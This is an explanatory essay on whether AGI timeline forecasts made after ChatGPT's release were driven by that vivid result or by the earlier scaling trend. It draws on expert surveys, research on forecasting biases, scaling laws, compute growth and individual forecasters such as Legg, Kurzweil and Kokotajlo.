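# Were AI timeline forecasts made after ChatGPT driven by the recent jump in capability or by the earlier trend?

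## What changed in late 2022, and what the question asks

An AI timeline forecast is a date, or a probability distribution over dates, for when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability. The most discussed level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Academics have surveyed experts about such dates since at least 2009, and forecasting websites and individual researchers now publish and update estimates.

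OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Over the following year, many forecasters shortened their AI timelines substantially. In the largest survey of AI researchers, the date by which machines had an even chance of outperforming people at every task was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. People disagree about whether ChatGPT caused these changes and whether it was a good reason for them.

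### Reading a median date

Suppose that in July 2022 a forecaster, Ana, gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 40% by 2045, 60% by 2055 and 80% by 2090. The remaining 20% covers later dates and the possibility that it never arrives. Her median date is the year by which she gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. She did not name that year, but a straight line between her answers for 2045 and 2055 puts it at 2050. Her horizon, the time from the forecast to the median date, is 28 years.

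Ana's median is 2050, but saying that she "expects AGI in 2050" leaves out the one in ten chance she gives it of arriving within eight years. A second forecaster who felt sure of a date between 2048 and 2052 could have the same median and a very different opinion.

Real surveys use a smoother version of the same procedure. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports two surveys by the research group AI Impacts, conducted from 12 June to 3 August 2022 and from 5 to 24 October 2023. Each respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. Half were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and filled in the number of years; the other half were given years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and filled in the probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three points (a gamma distribution, which starts at zero and has a long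 right tail), averaged the curves, and read off the year in which the average reaches 50%. The published median therefore comes from the averaged curve, not from the middle respondent's answer, and possibly no respondent gave it.

Comparing an early forecast date with a late one is useful only when both refer to the same event. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys forecast two similar-sounding milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is the point at which machines can do the same for every occupation. The 2023 medians for the two were 69 years apart. Other forecasters use their own definitions of AGI, only some of which include robotics.

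### The releases

Several releases and results could have moved opinion, and they began well before ChatGPT.

- May 2020: OpenAI presents GPT-3, a language model, which is a program that learns to continue text. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported that it could translate, answer questions and do three-digit arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its input. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and across eight models of increasing size performance on most tasks rose fairly smoothly.
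- March 2022: Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, show that developers had been training their models on too little data. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat one four times its size that had used the same computing budget. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, on which GPT-3 had managed 44%.
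- June 2022: the best model reaches 50% on MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests. Forecasters in a 2021 contest had predicted about 13%, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog on the future of AI.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT to the public.
- March 2023: OpenAI announces GPT-4. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model scores in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. Its MMLU score is 86.4%, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5.

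ChatGPT was a free website where anyone could chat by text with a language model. OpenAI had used human ratings of the model's replies to train it to answer questions and follow instructions. In its announcement, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a sibling of an existing model, InstructGPT, and said the underlying GPT-3.5 model had finished training in early 2022.

ChatGPT was a new product built largely on existing technology. Two days before its release, OpenAI had announced another model in the GPT-3.5 series, text-davinci-003. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022) described that model as better than its predecessors at complex instructions and longer writing. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, compared the chatbot to Netscape Navigator. Web browsers had existed since 1990, but most people discovered the internet only when Netscape arrived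 in 1994. People disagreed from the start about how far this comparison holds. In the forum thread *Have your timelines changed as a result of ChatGPT?*, one commenter thought GPT-3 could already do nearly everything the chatbot did, with more effort from the user. Another had tested text-davinci-003 on a trivia benchmark and found it somewhat better than the previous version, which would make ChatGPT more than a new interface.

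Anyone who gave a forecast in October 2023 had seen both ChatGPT and GPT-4. Grace and colleagues also point out that, over the previous year, two widely publicised open letters had warned about AI and governments had begun to discuss regulation. A difference between a 2022 forecast and a late-2023 forecast could reflect any of these events.

### Who makes the forecasts

Surveys of researchers ask people who publish on AI; the two AI Impacts surveys drew 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

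Forecasting platforms let users enter a prediction and revise it whenever they like. The best known is Metaculus. Its main AGI question has drawn nearly 2,000 forecasts, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

In a forecasting tournament, participants answer a fixed list of questions over a limited time. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the main one, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022. It ran for four months and had 169 participants, 80 of whom were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events.

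Individuals also publish their own forecasts, usually on blogs and often with reasons. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks several of these individuals' forecasts from 2023 to 2026.

None of these groups is a neutral sample. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that AI researchers know the technology but have no track record at predicting AGI. Platform users respond faster to news but may be unusually enthusiastic about the subject.

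### Three claims in one

"ChatGPT made everyone panic about timelines" combines three claims: that forecasts changed, that ChatGPT caused the change, and that the change was larger than the evidence warranted. People often argue for one of these and think they have shown another.

A forecast can change after an event without changing because of it, and a change the event did cause may still be reasonable. Suppose a homeowner expects the boiler to last ten more years, but lowers the estimate to four soon after the neighbour's boiler bursts. The burst may not be the reason. An engineer may have found corrosion in the homeowner's boiler that same week, and the homeowner would have said four years anyway. Even if the burst was the whole reason, four years may be about right, because the two boilers could be the same model from the same year, which would make one failure evidence about the other.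 The homeowner could also lower the estimate too far for reasons unrelated to the burst, such as panic over a little harmless rust in the engineer's report.

The claim that AI forecasts moved is well supported. Sarma and colleagues found that surveys, forecasting platforms and models that project from computing power all shifted towards earlier dates. The claim that ChatGPT caused the shift is very common, but usually comes without separate support. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* states that ChatGPT's release "vastly accelerated these timelines". 80,000 Hours treats the 13-year change in the surveys as a sign that researchers were as surprised as everybody else by the success of ChatGPT and similar models. That may well be right, but a before-and-after difference cannot establish it.

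Some people's AGI timelines hardly changed after ChatGPT. One participant in *Have your timelines changed as a result of ChatGPT?* had seen other language models and barely changed their estimate, but said that short timelines now felt "a lot more real". Another kept the same date for AGI but expected narrower systems that would still upend schools and workplaces to arrive sooner. Someone who heard either of them talk in December 2022 could easily have thought that they now expected AGI much sooner.

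### The counterfactual

Testing whether the recent jump in capability drove a forecast means comparing that forecast with what the same person would have said if asked the same question in mid-2022, with the facts then public.

Ana's median forecast in July 2022 was 2050. Suppose it was 2038 a year later, but that she would have said 2041 in July 2022 if she had first spent a week reading the published results, including Chinchilla and the jump on MATH. Nine of the twelve years of revision would then come from facts available before ChatGPT existed, and three from whatever happened afterwards. ChatGPT could still have caused most of the revision by prompting her to look at the older facts, even though it supplied little of the evidence.

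Nobody observes the 2041 figure. The 2022 AI Impacts survey was conducted at the right time, a few months before ChatGPT's release, but its answers depended on what researchers had happened to notice. The 2023 survey had nearly four times as many respondents, so most of them had not answered the 2022 survey.

One forecaster, Matthew Barnett, left a fairly complete account of why his forecast changed. In April 2022 he publicly offered a bet against people with short timelines. By December, in *Updating my AI timelines* (2022), his median had fallen to about 2047 for "transformative AI", which he defined as world output growing more than 30% in a year or an event of comparable significance. Experience with language models, including ChatGPT, had persuaded him that long chains of reasoning were a weaker barrier than he had thought. But he attributed this revision to "my own prior state of ignorance"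 rather than to major new abilities in GPT-3.5. He had tried the earlier models and got incoherent dialogue because he lacked good prompts.

Barnett gave other reasons too. A statistical model he had built produced a median of 2037, and he had underestimated how much companies might spend on training. Almost everyone else also seemed to be shortening their timelines, which he counted as evidence even after allowing for a bandwagon effect. ChatGPT was plainly one cause, but if his account is accurate, he could have made much of the same revision in mid-2022 had he been better at writing prompts.

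### Bias and justified updating

Two errors come up repeatedly in this debate. Anchoring is keeping an estimate too close to a number or example that happens to be in mind. It can work in either direction. Ana might stick to a forecast of 2050 because she gave it last year, or she might judge all of AI by one fluent chatbot. The recency effect is giving the latest events more weight than they deserve as evidence, such as weighing last month's release more heavily than two years of steady results.

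Justified updating, by contrast, means revising a forecast by as much as the new evidence supports. In probability theory, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence would be if the forecast event were going to happen than if it were not. Ana gave AGI by 2045 a 40% chance, or odds of 40 to 60. If she judges that a chatbot this good, this soon, is twice as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2045 as in one where it does not, her new odds are 80 to 60, which is a chance of about 57%. Raising her forecast to 80% would be an overreaction, and raising it only to 42% would be an underreaction.

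The hard part is estimating the "twice as likely", a number that no one can look up and that depends on what Ana already expected. If she had been nearly certain that such a chatbot would appear around then, she would learn almost nothing from its arrival and should stay close to 40%. So it matters a lot whether the earlier trend was visible, and to whom.

The same rule implies that a forecaster should not be able to predict which way the next revision will go, a point that *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* raises about its own data. In those data, forecast dates moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. 80,000 Hours' later piece *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes people becoming much more excited and then changing their minds back. Such reversals do not prove bias, since good evidence can point one way and then the other, but they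 have kept people arguing about 2022.

There are three positions in that argument. On the vivid-result view, most forecasters would have given clearly later dates in mid-2022, and they moved to earlier ones more because ChatGPT impressed them than because of its value as evidence. On the trend view, anyone who knew the published record in mid-2022 already had grounds for an early date, and many later forecasts only caught up with that record. On the learning view, the mid-2022 dates would also have been later, but forecasters were right to move because ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed them things about language models that the earlier record had left open. An average over thousands of respondents may well include people of all three kinds.

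## The case that a vivid recent result drove the forecasts

On the vivid-result view, forecast dates for AGI moved after ChatGPT because the technology had become far more visible and was impressive to use, and much less because it revealed anything new. OpenAI had added a free chat window to largely existing technology, and Sarma and colleagues cite a figure of 100 million users for the website within two months.

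Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to direct MIT's AI laboratory, described the underlying mistake five years before ChatGPT. He argued in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017) that people judge machines the way they judge one another. If a person says that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park, we can safely assume that she can also tell us what shape a frisbee is and whether you can eat one. Software that produces the same caption may be unable to answer either question. Brooks called this mistake confusing performance with competence, and he made the same complaint about language models after GPT-4 came out. But ChatGPT could answer both frisbee questions, so at least some of what impressed people in 2022 was competence of the kind he had said was missing.

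Sarma and colleagues note that AGI dates on forecasting platforms often move earlier soon after a major model release. This seems to support the view that a vivid recent result drove the forecasts. But platforms are good at reacting quickly to news, and the speed of a reaction doesn't show whether the dates moved by the right amount.

Recent results may sway AI forecasts unusually easily, because a forecaster who names a distant year can wait decades to find out that it was wrong, whereas a weather forecaster who overreacts to one warm day finds out by the end of the week. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, drew on research into expert judgement and concluded that "the task is simply not suited for good expert performance". Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, added that experts in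 this area are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than their unaided judgement.

If that is right, something other than evidence must explain the rest of the change in forecasts. Psychologists and economists have studied several possible causes, which have different implications for AI timelines.

### Anchoring

In the classic experiment, described in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100 in front of participants. The wheel appeared random, but they had rigged it to stop at either 10 or 65. Each participant said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen 10 and 45 among people who had seen 65. Paying participants for accuracy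 did not reduce the number's effect on their estimates.

How anchoring affects AI forecasts depends on the anchor. Ana, the forecaster from the previous section, gave a median of 2050 in July 2022. If that number is her anchor, she will move too little when ChatGPT appears, which is the opposite of overreacting to a vivid result. The anchor could also be someone else's number, such as an AI company head's forecast that AGI is five years away, or the current median on a Metaculus question. Then she would drift towards it even if she had good reasons to ignore it. So anchoring could spread a shift towards early dates through a community, but it can't easily start one, because somebody has to supply the first early number.

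A direct test of anchoring would be to show half of a group of forecasters the year 2030 and the other half 2080, tell them the number is arbitrary, and then ask when they expect AGI. The AI Impacts surveys were a little like this, with half of the respondents given fixed probabilities and the other half fixed years. Any of those numbers could anchor the answers, though the two tasks also differ in other ways. Sarma and colleagues report that changing how a question frames a single milestone can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

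The 2022 and 2023 surveys used the same mix of question types, so framing doesn't explain the difference between their results. But rewording a question can move the median forecast about as far as it moved between the two surveys, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. This shows that researchers aren't firmly committed to their dates.

### Availability

People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman called this the availability heuristic and tested it in *Availability* (1973). They read people lists of 39 names, some with 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others with the sexes reversed. Of the 99 people asked whether their list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names, which were easier to recall.

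This fits the vivid-result view much better than it fits anchoring. Someone who estimates how close AI is to human ability by recalling what it can do will recall what they have seen for themselves. In mid-2022 that might have been a clumsy voice assistant and a newspaper article about chess. By January 2023 it included an afternoon talking to ChatGPT. Published test results had hardly changed in between, but few people would have recalled those.

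If availability bias drove the forecasts, they should have moved when a result became easy to experience, even if specialists had known about it for months. They should have drifted back as the novelty wore off, unless something equally striking replaced it. They should also have moved too far even for milestones that have little to do with chatbots, such as robots that can do plumbing.

People who had never used a language model should probably change their forecasts the most, but this doesn't help settle the question because they also had the most to learn. Using ChatGPT was vivid for Matthew Barnett, who had struggled to get sensible dialogue out of earlier models, but it also corrected a factual mistake.

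### Extrapolating the latest value

Economists have found a related habit among investors. Greenwood and Shleifer (2014), in *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*, compared six surveys of American investors' expectations, covering parts of the period from 1963 to 2011. Investors expected high returns when share prices had recently risen and low returns when they had recently fallen. Actual returns tended to move in the opposite direction from these expectations, and were lower than usual after the periods of greatest optimism.

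Investors might have had private reasons for their optimism, so Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues ran an experiment, reported in *Overreaction in Expectations* (2023). Participants saw 40 past values of a computer-generated series and then forecast its next values over many rounds. The researchers controlled how persistent the series was, meaning how much of any departure from the average carried over to the next period, so they knew the best possible forecast each time. On average, participants put too much weight on the most recent value. The overreaction was worse for less persistent series and for forecasts further ahead.

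Overreaction to a recent result could be proportionally larger in longer-range forecasts. If half of each departure from average carries over to the next period, a value 10 points above average should lead to a forecast of 5 points above average for the next period and only 0.3 for the fifth. Someone who thinks 80% carries over will forecast 8 points for the next period, which is 60% too high, and 3.3 for the fifth, which is more than ten times the correct figure. AGI forecasts usually cover decades, so by this reasoning they are about the worst case.

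Overreaction was weakest where changes persisted, and AI's abilities do persist. Once one model has passed a bar exam, later ones don't sink back to the average of the past decade, so forecasters in 2023 were right to treat GPT-4's level as permanent. But a faster pace of improvement may not last. For example, a forecaster might think AI has 60 points left to gain on some scale of ability. If AI had been gaining 3 points a year but gained 6 last year, the remaining gain would take 20 years at the old pace and 10 at the new one. If last year was a fluke, using the new pace would make the forecast date a decade too early.

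Brooks gave an example of this in his 2017 essay. The memory of a $400 iPod roughly doubled each year for several years and reached 160 gigabytes in 2007. If the doubling had continued, a 2017 model would have held about 160,000 gigabytes. The best iPhone of that year held 256 gigabytes, because hardly anyone wanted to carry more music than that. Brooks was warning against trusting any exponential trend for too long, so his example also counts against forecasters who gave early dates because of a long trend and ignored ChatGPT.

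Extrapolation and availability both predict that forecast dates will move later when progress seems slow and earlier when it picks up. The individual forecasts mentioned in the previous section moved in roughly this way between 2023 and 2026, although real changes in the pace of progress would have produced the same pattern.

### Earlier booms

If vivid successes drive AI forecasts, earlier successes should have done so too. In the 1950s and 1960s, when programs began to prove theorems and play passable draughts, people should have predicted early dates, and they should have predicted later ones once funding and enthusiasm had dried up.

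Some famous predictions fit this pattern, such as the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon's in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. But people remember his prediction because it was bold and wrong, and it may not have been typical. A better guide is a 1972 poll by the AI researcher Donald Michie, who asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence how long it would be before computers showed intelligence "at adult human level". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints his results as percentages, but the figures add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. In that case, one person answered 10 years, 17 answered 20 years, 19 answered 50 years and 25 answered more than 50. The middle answer was 50 years, or 2022.

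That is a cautious result for the end of a boom. Müller and Bostrom describe 1972 and 1973 as turning points for the field, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* and the Lighthill report attacked AI research in Britain. Some of Michie's respondents may already have become less optimistic. Even so, Simon's optimism was apparently never the majority view among specialists, or no longer was by then.

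A later poll gives the vivid-result view a little support. At a conference in 2006 to mark the field's fiftieth anniversary, organisers asked when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said more than 50 years and 41% said never. The other 19% expected it within 50 years, compared with 60% in Michie's poll, if his figures are counts. Expectations were lower in 2006, before the current wave of neural networks, than at the end of the first boom. However, the two questions were worded differently, and Müller and Bostrom's account of Michie's poll shows no "never" option.

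The polls after 2006 show how much such differences matter:

| Year of poll | Respondents | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 21 people at a conference on AGI | Passing the Turing test | 2040 |
| 2011 | 35 people at the Winter Intelligence Conference | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
| 2012 | 72 people from two AGI conferences | Doing most human professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
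| 2013 | 29 of the 100 most-cited AI authors | The same | 2050 |

According to Müller and Bostrom, the 2009 and 2011 groups overlapped significantly, yet their medians were ten years apart. The medians of the last two groups were also ten years apart, although both groups answered the same question within about half a year of each other. A poll's median can easily shift by a decade because of who answers it.

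Armstrong and Sotala compiled a database of 257 published predictions about AI going back to the 1950s. They could extract a single date for human-level AI from each of 95 predictions. Their most quoted finding is that predictors most often put AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were writing. Müller and Bostrom repeat the point, but give the usual distance as about 25 years.

The finding is weaker than its reputation. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that result to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert, so several people appeared in both groups. Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by who had made them. Across all groups, 36% of predictions put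 AI between 10 and 25 years away. The share was 54% among researchers working specifically on AGI but only 27% among other AI researchers, 23% of whose predictions put it more than 75 years away. The database also consists of people who chose to publish a date, and it seems to count Michie's whole poll as one prediction.

AI Impacts found that older and newer predictions have fairly similar distributions, except for the very oldest. It takes this as a weak sign that evidence has little effect on new predictions.

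The pattern of always predicting AI in "about 20 years" conflicts with the vivid-result view, though critics of AI forecasting often cite the two as if they supported each other. If forecasters always give the same horizon, then neither past successes nor anything else made them bolder. The 2023 forecasts also departed from that pattern. If AI researchers had kept to a fixed horizon after ChatGPT, the AI Impacts median for HLMI would have moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2061 in the 2023 survey. It moved to 2047 instead, which cut the horizon from 38 years to 24.

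Someone who holds the vivid-result view can reply that ChatGPT was a new kind of success. Millions of people followed computers' victories over the champions of chess and Go, but they couldn't use the winning machines for their own work. This reply is plausible, but if ChatGPT was so different, the earlier booms offer little support for the vivid-result view.

### Agreeing about the present, disagreeing about 2030

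On the simplest version of this view, people base their forecasts on what AI can do today. Recent surveys by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, allow a rough check. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked American adults and Anthropic's staff mostly the same questions. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, Park's (2026) Korean summary of the study, 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees answered in August 2026. Both groups said when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery.

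Staff and the public had similar views of what AI could already do, but 91% of staff expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of staff thought AI could do at least 80% of their current work by then, while only 5% of American workers thought so about their own.

If beliefs about current ability determined people's forecasts, these answers should have been much closer. The groups must differ in how fast they expect AI to improve, and a single impressive demonstration that both have seen can't explain that difference. Employees of an AI company have seen several generations of models, and may also have seen unreleased ones. But they chose to work there, and many will profit if the optimists are right, so their answers may not simply be better informed.

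Availability could still play a part through personal experience. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% say it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. Someone whose job has changed that much sees a vivid example every day. They also have better evidence than most people about what AI can do in at least one job, and a survey can't separate the effect of that evidence from the effect of the vivid example.

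The public's answers changed little from month to month. Park reports that when the pollsters repeated the questions in September with 7,613 adults, the share expecting Nobel-level discoveries by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%, the largest change on any question.

### When a big change is reasonable

The main difficulty for the vivid-result view is that people who reason soundly also change their forecasts a lot after large events. A doctor who changes a diagnosis after seeing an X-ray is reacting to something vivid and recent, and is usually right to do so.

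For someone as uncertain as Ana, one moderately surprising result can justify bringing her median forward by 13 years, from 2050 to 2037. In July 2022 she gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2045, which puts her at about 24% for 2037. To make 2037 her median, she has to raise that 24% to 50%. Her odds must go from 24 to 76 to even, so the new evidence has to be about three times as likely if AGI is coming by 2037 as it is if AGI is coming later or never. She might think, for instance, that a chatbot as good as ChatGPT had a 60% chance of appearing by the end of 2022 in the first case and a 20% chance in the second.

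The best reply is that ChatGPT was not very informative about when AGI would arrive. Ana should compare it with what she could already have known, and by mid-2022 a diligent reader could have known about GPT-3, Chinchilla and the jump in performance on MATH. A chatbot built on GPT-3.5 was close to what that reader would have expected whether AGI was near or far, so the likelihood ratio falls towards one and the forecast barely changes.

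This reply only works for people who already knew the earlier results. For everyone else, ChatGPT was a quick way to learn about them, and revising a forecast after learning a fact is not a bias, even if the fact is two years old. The view is therefore most interesting when applied to well-informed people, some of whom did change their forecasts. In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the founding research on neural networks, both gave earlier dates than they had before. To call that an overreaction, one has to show either that the published results of mid-2022 already justified their new dates or that nothing since then did.

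## The case that the trend already pointed to early dates

On the trend view, results published by mid-2022 already justified early dates for AGI. Supporters point to regular patterns in how language models improve, which researchers measured between 2020 and 2022, and to a few people who predicted AGI for the late 2020s well before ChatGPT's release.

### Scaling laws

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. They measure its errors by the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large body of text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.30. Raising that probability to 20% lowers the loss to 1.61.

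Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve. When the models had enough data and training time, the results fitted a power law:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only encode vocabulary and word position. The formula gives a loss of about 2.30 for 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2, and about 1.60 for 175 billion, the size of GPT-3. So a model 117 times larger should give the right token a typical probability of 20% instead of 10%. Each doubling in size cuts the loss by about 5%.

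Kaplan's team published this in January 2020, four months before OpenAI presented GPT-3. Their largest model was less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. They found similar laws for data and for compute, the total calculation used in training. Ten times as much compute, used efficiently, cuts the loss by about 11%. They saw no sign of the curves bending at the upper end, but noted that the loss must eventually level off.

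*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the Chinchilla paper of March 2022, corrected the advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's team had recommended a model 5.5 times bigger and 1.8 times as much data. The Chinchilla team trained over 400 models and concluded that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2 in this case. They traced part of the disagreement to a training setting that Kaplan's team had kept the same for runs of every length, which made shorter runs look worse than necessary. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while most large models of the time had used about 300 billion. Other groups have since replicated the equal-growth result, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024).

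### How fast compute was growing

Scaling laws relate performance to resources, so a forecaster who wants a date also needs to know how fast those resources will grow. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the compute used to train 123 notable AI systems going back to 1952. Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months. After that it doubled about every 6 months, except among a group of very large models that began with the Go program AlphaGo in late 2015, where it doubled about every 10 months.

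The paper also lists earlier estimates that disagree wildly. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez had found a doubling time of 3.4 months in 2018, and Alex Lyzhov had argued in 2021 that growth had since nearly stalled. Someone who wanted to project compute from mid-2022 to mid-2030 could have chosen any of these:

| Estimate | Period it covers | Doubling time | Growth over eight years at that rate |
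|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | about 300 million times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary models | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | about 120,000 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, largest models | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | about 830 times |
| Lyzhov | 2018–2020 | over 2 years | less than 16 times |

Compute had clearly grown enormously, but people could look at the same record and disagree widely about what would happen next. Sevilla and colleagues mention one analysis that concluded the growth was unsustainable and might already be slowing.

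Growth in training compute didn't slow. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts it at five times a year for leading language models since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. A forecaster who had trusted the 10-month doubling time for the largest models would have expected only about 2.3 times a year. Compute was also the right thing to watch. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that it had contributed even more to progress than better algorithms had, though that paper came out over a year after ChatGPT.

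People who agreed on the facts could still draw opposite conclusions from them. In the comments on *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), a few forecasting enthusiasts discussed what Chinchilla meant for timelines. For anyone who extrapolated test scores, it implied earlier AGI, because the same money now bought a better model. But some forecasters assumed that AGI would need about as many parameters as the brain has synapses, and for them it implied later AGI, because a model of that size now needed far more data. One commenter calculated that the median compute requirement under the brain-based method rose by a factor of about 300, which is seven years of growth at a 10-month doubling time.

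### Extrapolating GPT-3's test results

Loss measures how well a model predicts the next word, which few people care about in itself. Lukas Finnveden tried to connect loss to more useful abilities in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), two years before ChatGPT.

OpenAI had reported test results for eight sizes of GPT-3. Finnveden sorted the tests into 11 categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic, and rescaled the scores so that 0 meant random guessing and 1 meant the best possible result. He plotted the scores against the logarithm of each model's loss and drew straight lines and S-curves through them. Then he used Kaplan's scaling laws to work out how much compute it would take to reach any point on those curves.

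The full-sized GPT-3 performed about as well as the smaller versions suggested it would. The exceptions were arithmetic and unscrambling words, where performance barely improved among the small models and then rose rapidly. Finnveden estimated that near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times more compute, which would have cost around $1 billion in 2020. He thought 100,000 to a million times more would more likely than not be enough. That would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at the time, but perhaps only $1 billion to $10 billion after another five to ten years of improvements in hardware and software.

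Finnveden has since checked the extrapolation twice. In April 2022 he added PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, which roughly continued the trend. In May 2023 he added GPT-4, using Epoch's estimate of its training compute and the Chinchilla version of the scaling laws. GPT-4 did better than expected on grade-school science questions, worse on two tests of reading and common sense, and as expected on a fourth test. On average, it matched the trend. Finnveden thought this might be slightly disappointing, since algorithms had improved in the meantime.

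He had drawn the trend lines for that comparison through only GPT-3 and PaLM, which both came out before ChatGPT. Someone in mid-2022 who knew how much compute OpenAI was putting into GPT-4 could have predicted its average score on those tests fairly well. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the trend view, though it covers only four tests, and models were already close to the maximum score on them.

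Extrapolation could also fail badly. The MATH result surprised forecasters in June 2022 even though they had access to the scaling laws. But that surprise came before ChatGPT, so a forecaster who took it seriously would have moved to earlier dates that summer.

The larger problem is getting from test scores to a date for AGI. Finnveden thought that a model with near-perfect scores could automate customer service and routine office work, but probably not most of the economy. To estimate dates, he used a draft report by Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that compared the size of AI models with the brain. His extrapolation fitted her estimates well. But in 2020 Cotra's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was about 2050, and she didn't move it earlier until August 2022. The trend in test scores was therefore compatible with a date as late as 2050.

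### People who gave early dates

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, is the best-known example. Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) reported that Legg expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. On 31 December 2011, Legg wrote that he was leaving his forecast unchanged at "a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025", which has a median of about 2027. He said he had held roughly this view since 1999.

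Legg's forecast hardly changed after ChatGPT. In October 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, as IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* reported. His 2011 distribution had given AGI about a one in four chance of arriving before that interview. Ruling out the years that had passed without AGI, and changing nothing else, would have moved his median to about 2029, close to the date he gave. In a more recent interview, covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he kept the date but said it was for an AI that can do the mental work most people typically do. He expects one that matches exceptional human achievements three to six years later.

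Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, forecast in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $10,000 that he was right, and he kept the same date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Like Legg, he relied mainly on the long-run growth of computing power, since neither had any language models worth extrapolating from when they first made their forecasts.

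Daniel Kokotajlo did have language models to work from. In August 2021, while at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, he published *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a year-by-year story of the next five years. In the story, companies tune language models into chatbots in 2022 that are "fun to talk to but erratic", and the hype becomes "insane" in 2023. By 2025 developers are less interested in making models bigger than in letting them run longer before they answer, and in 2026 AI assistants finally become useful. He later wrote that when he finished the story, "my AI timelines median was something like 2029".

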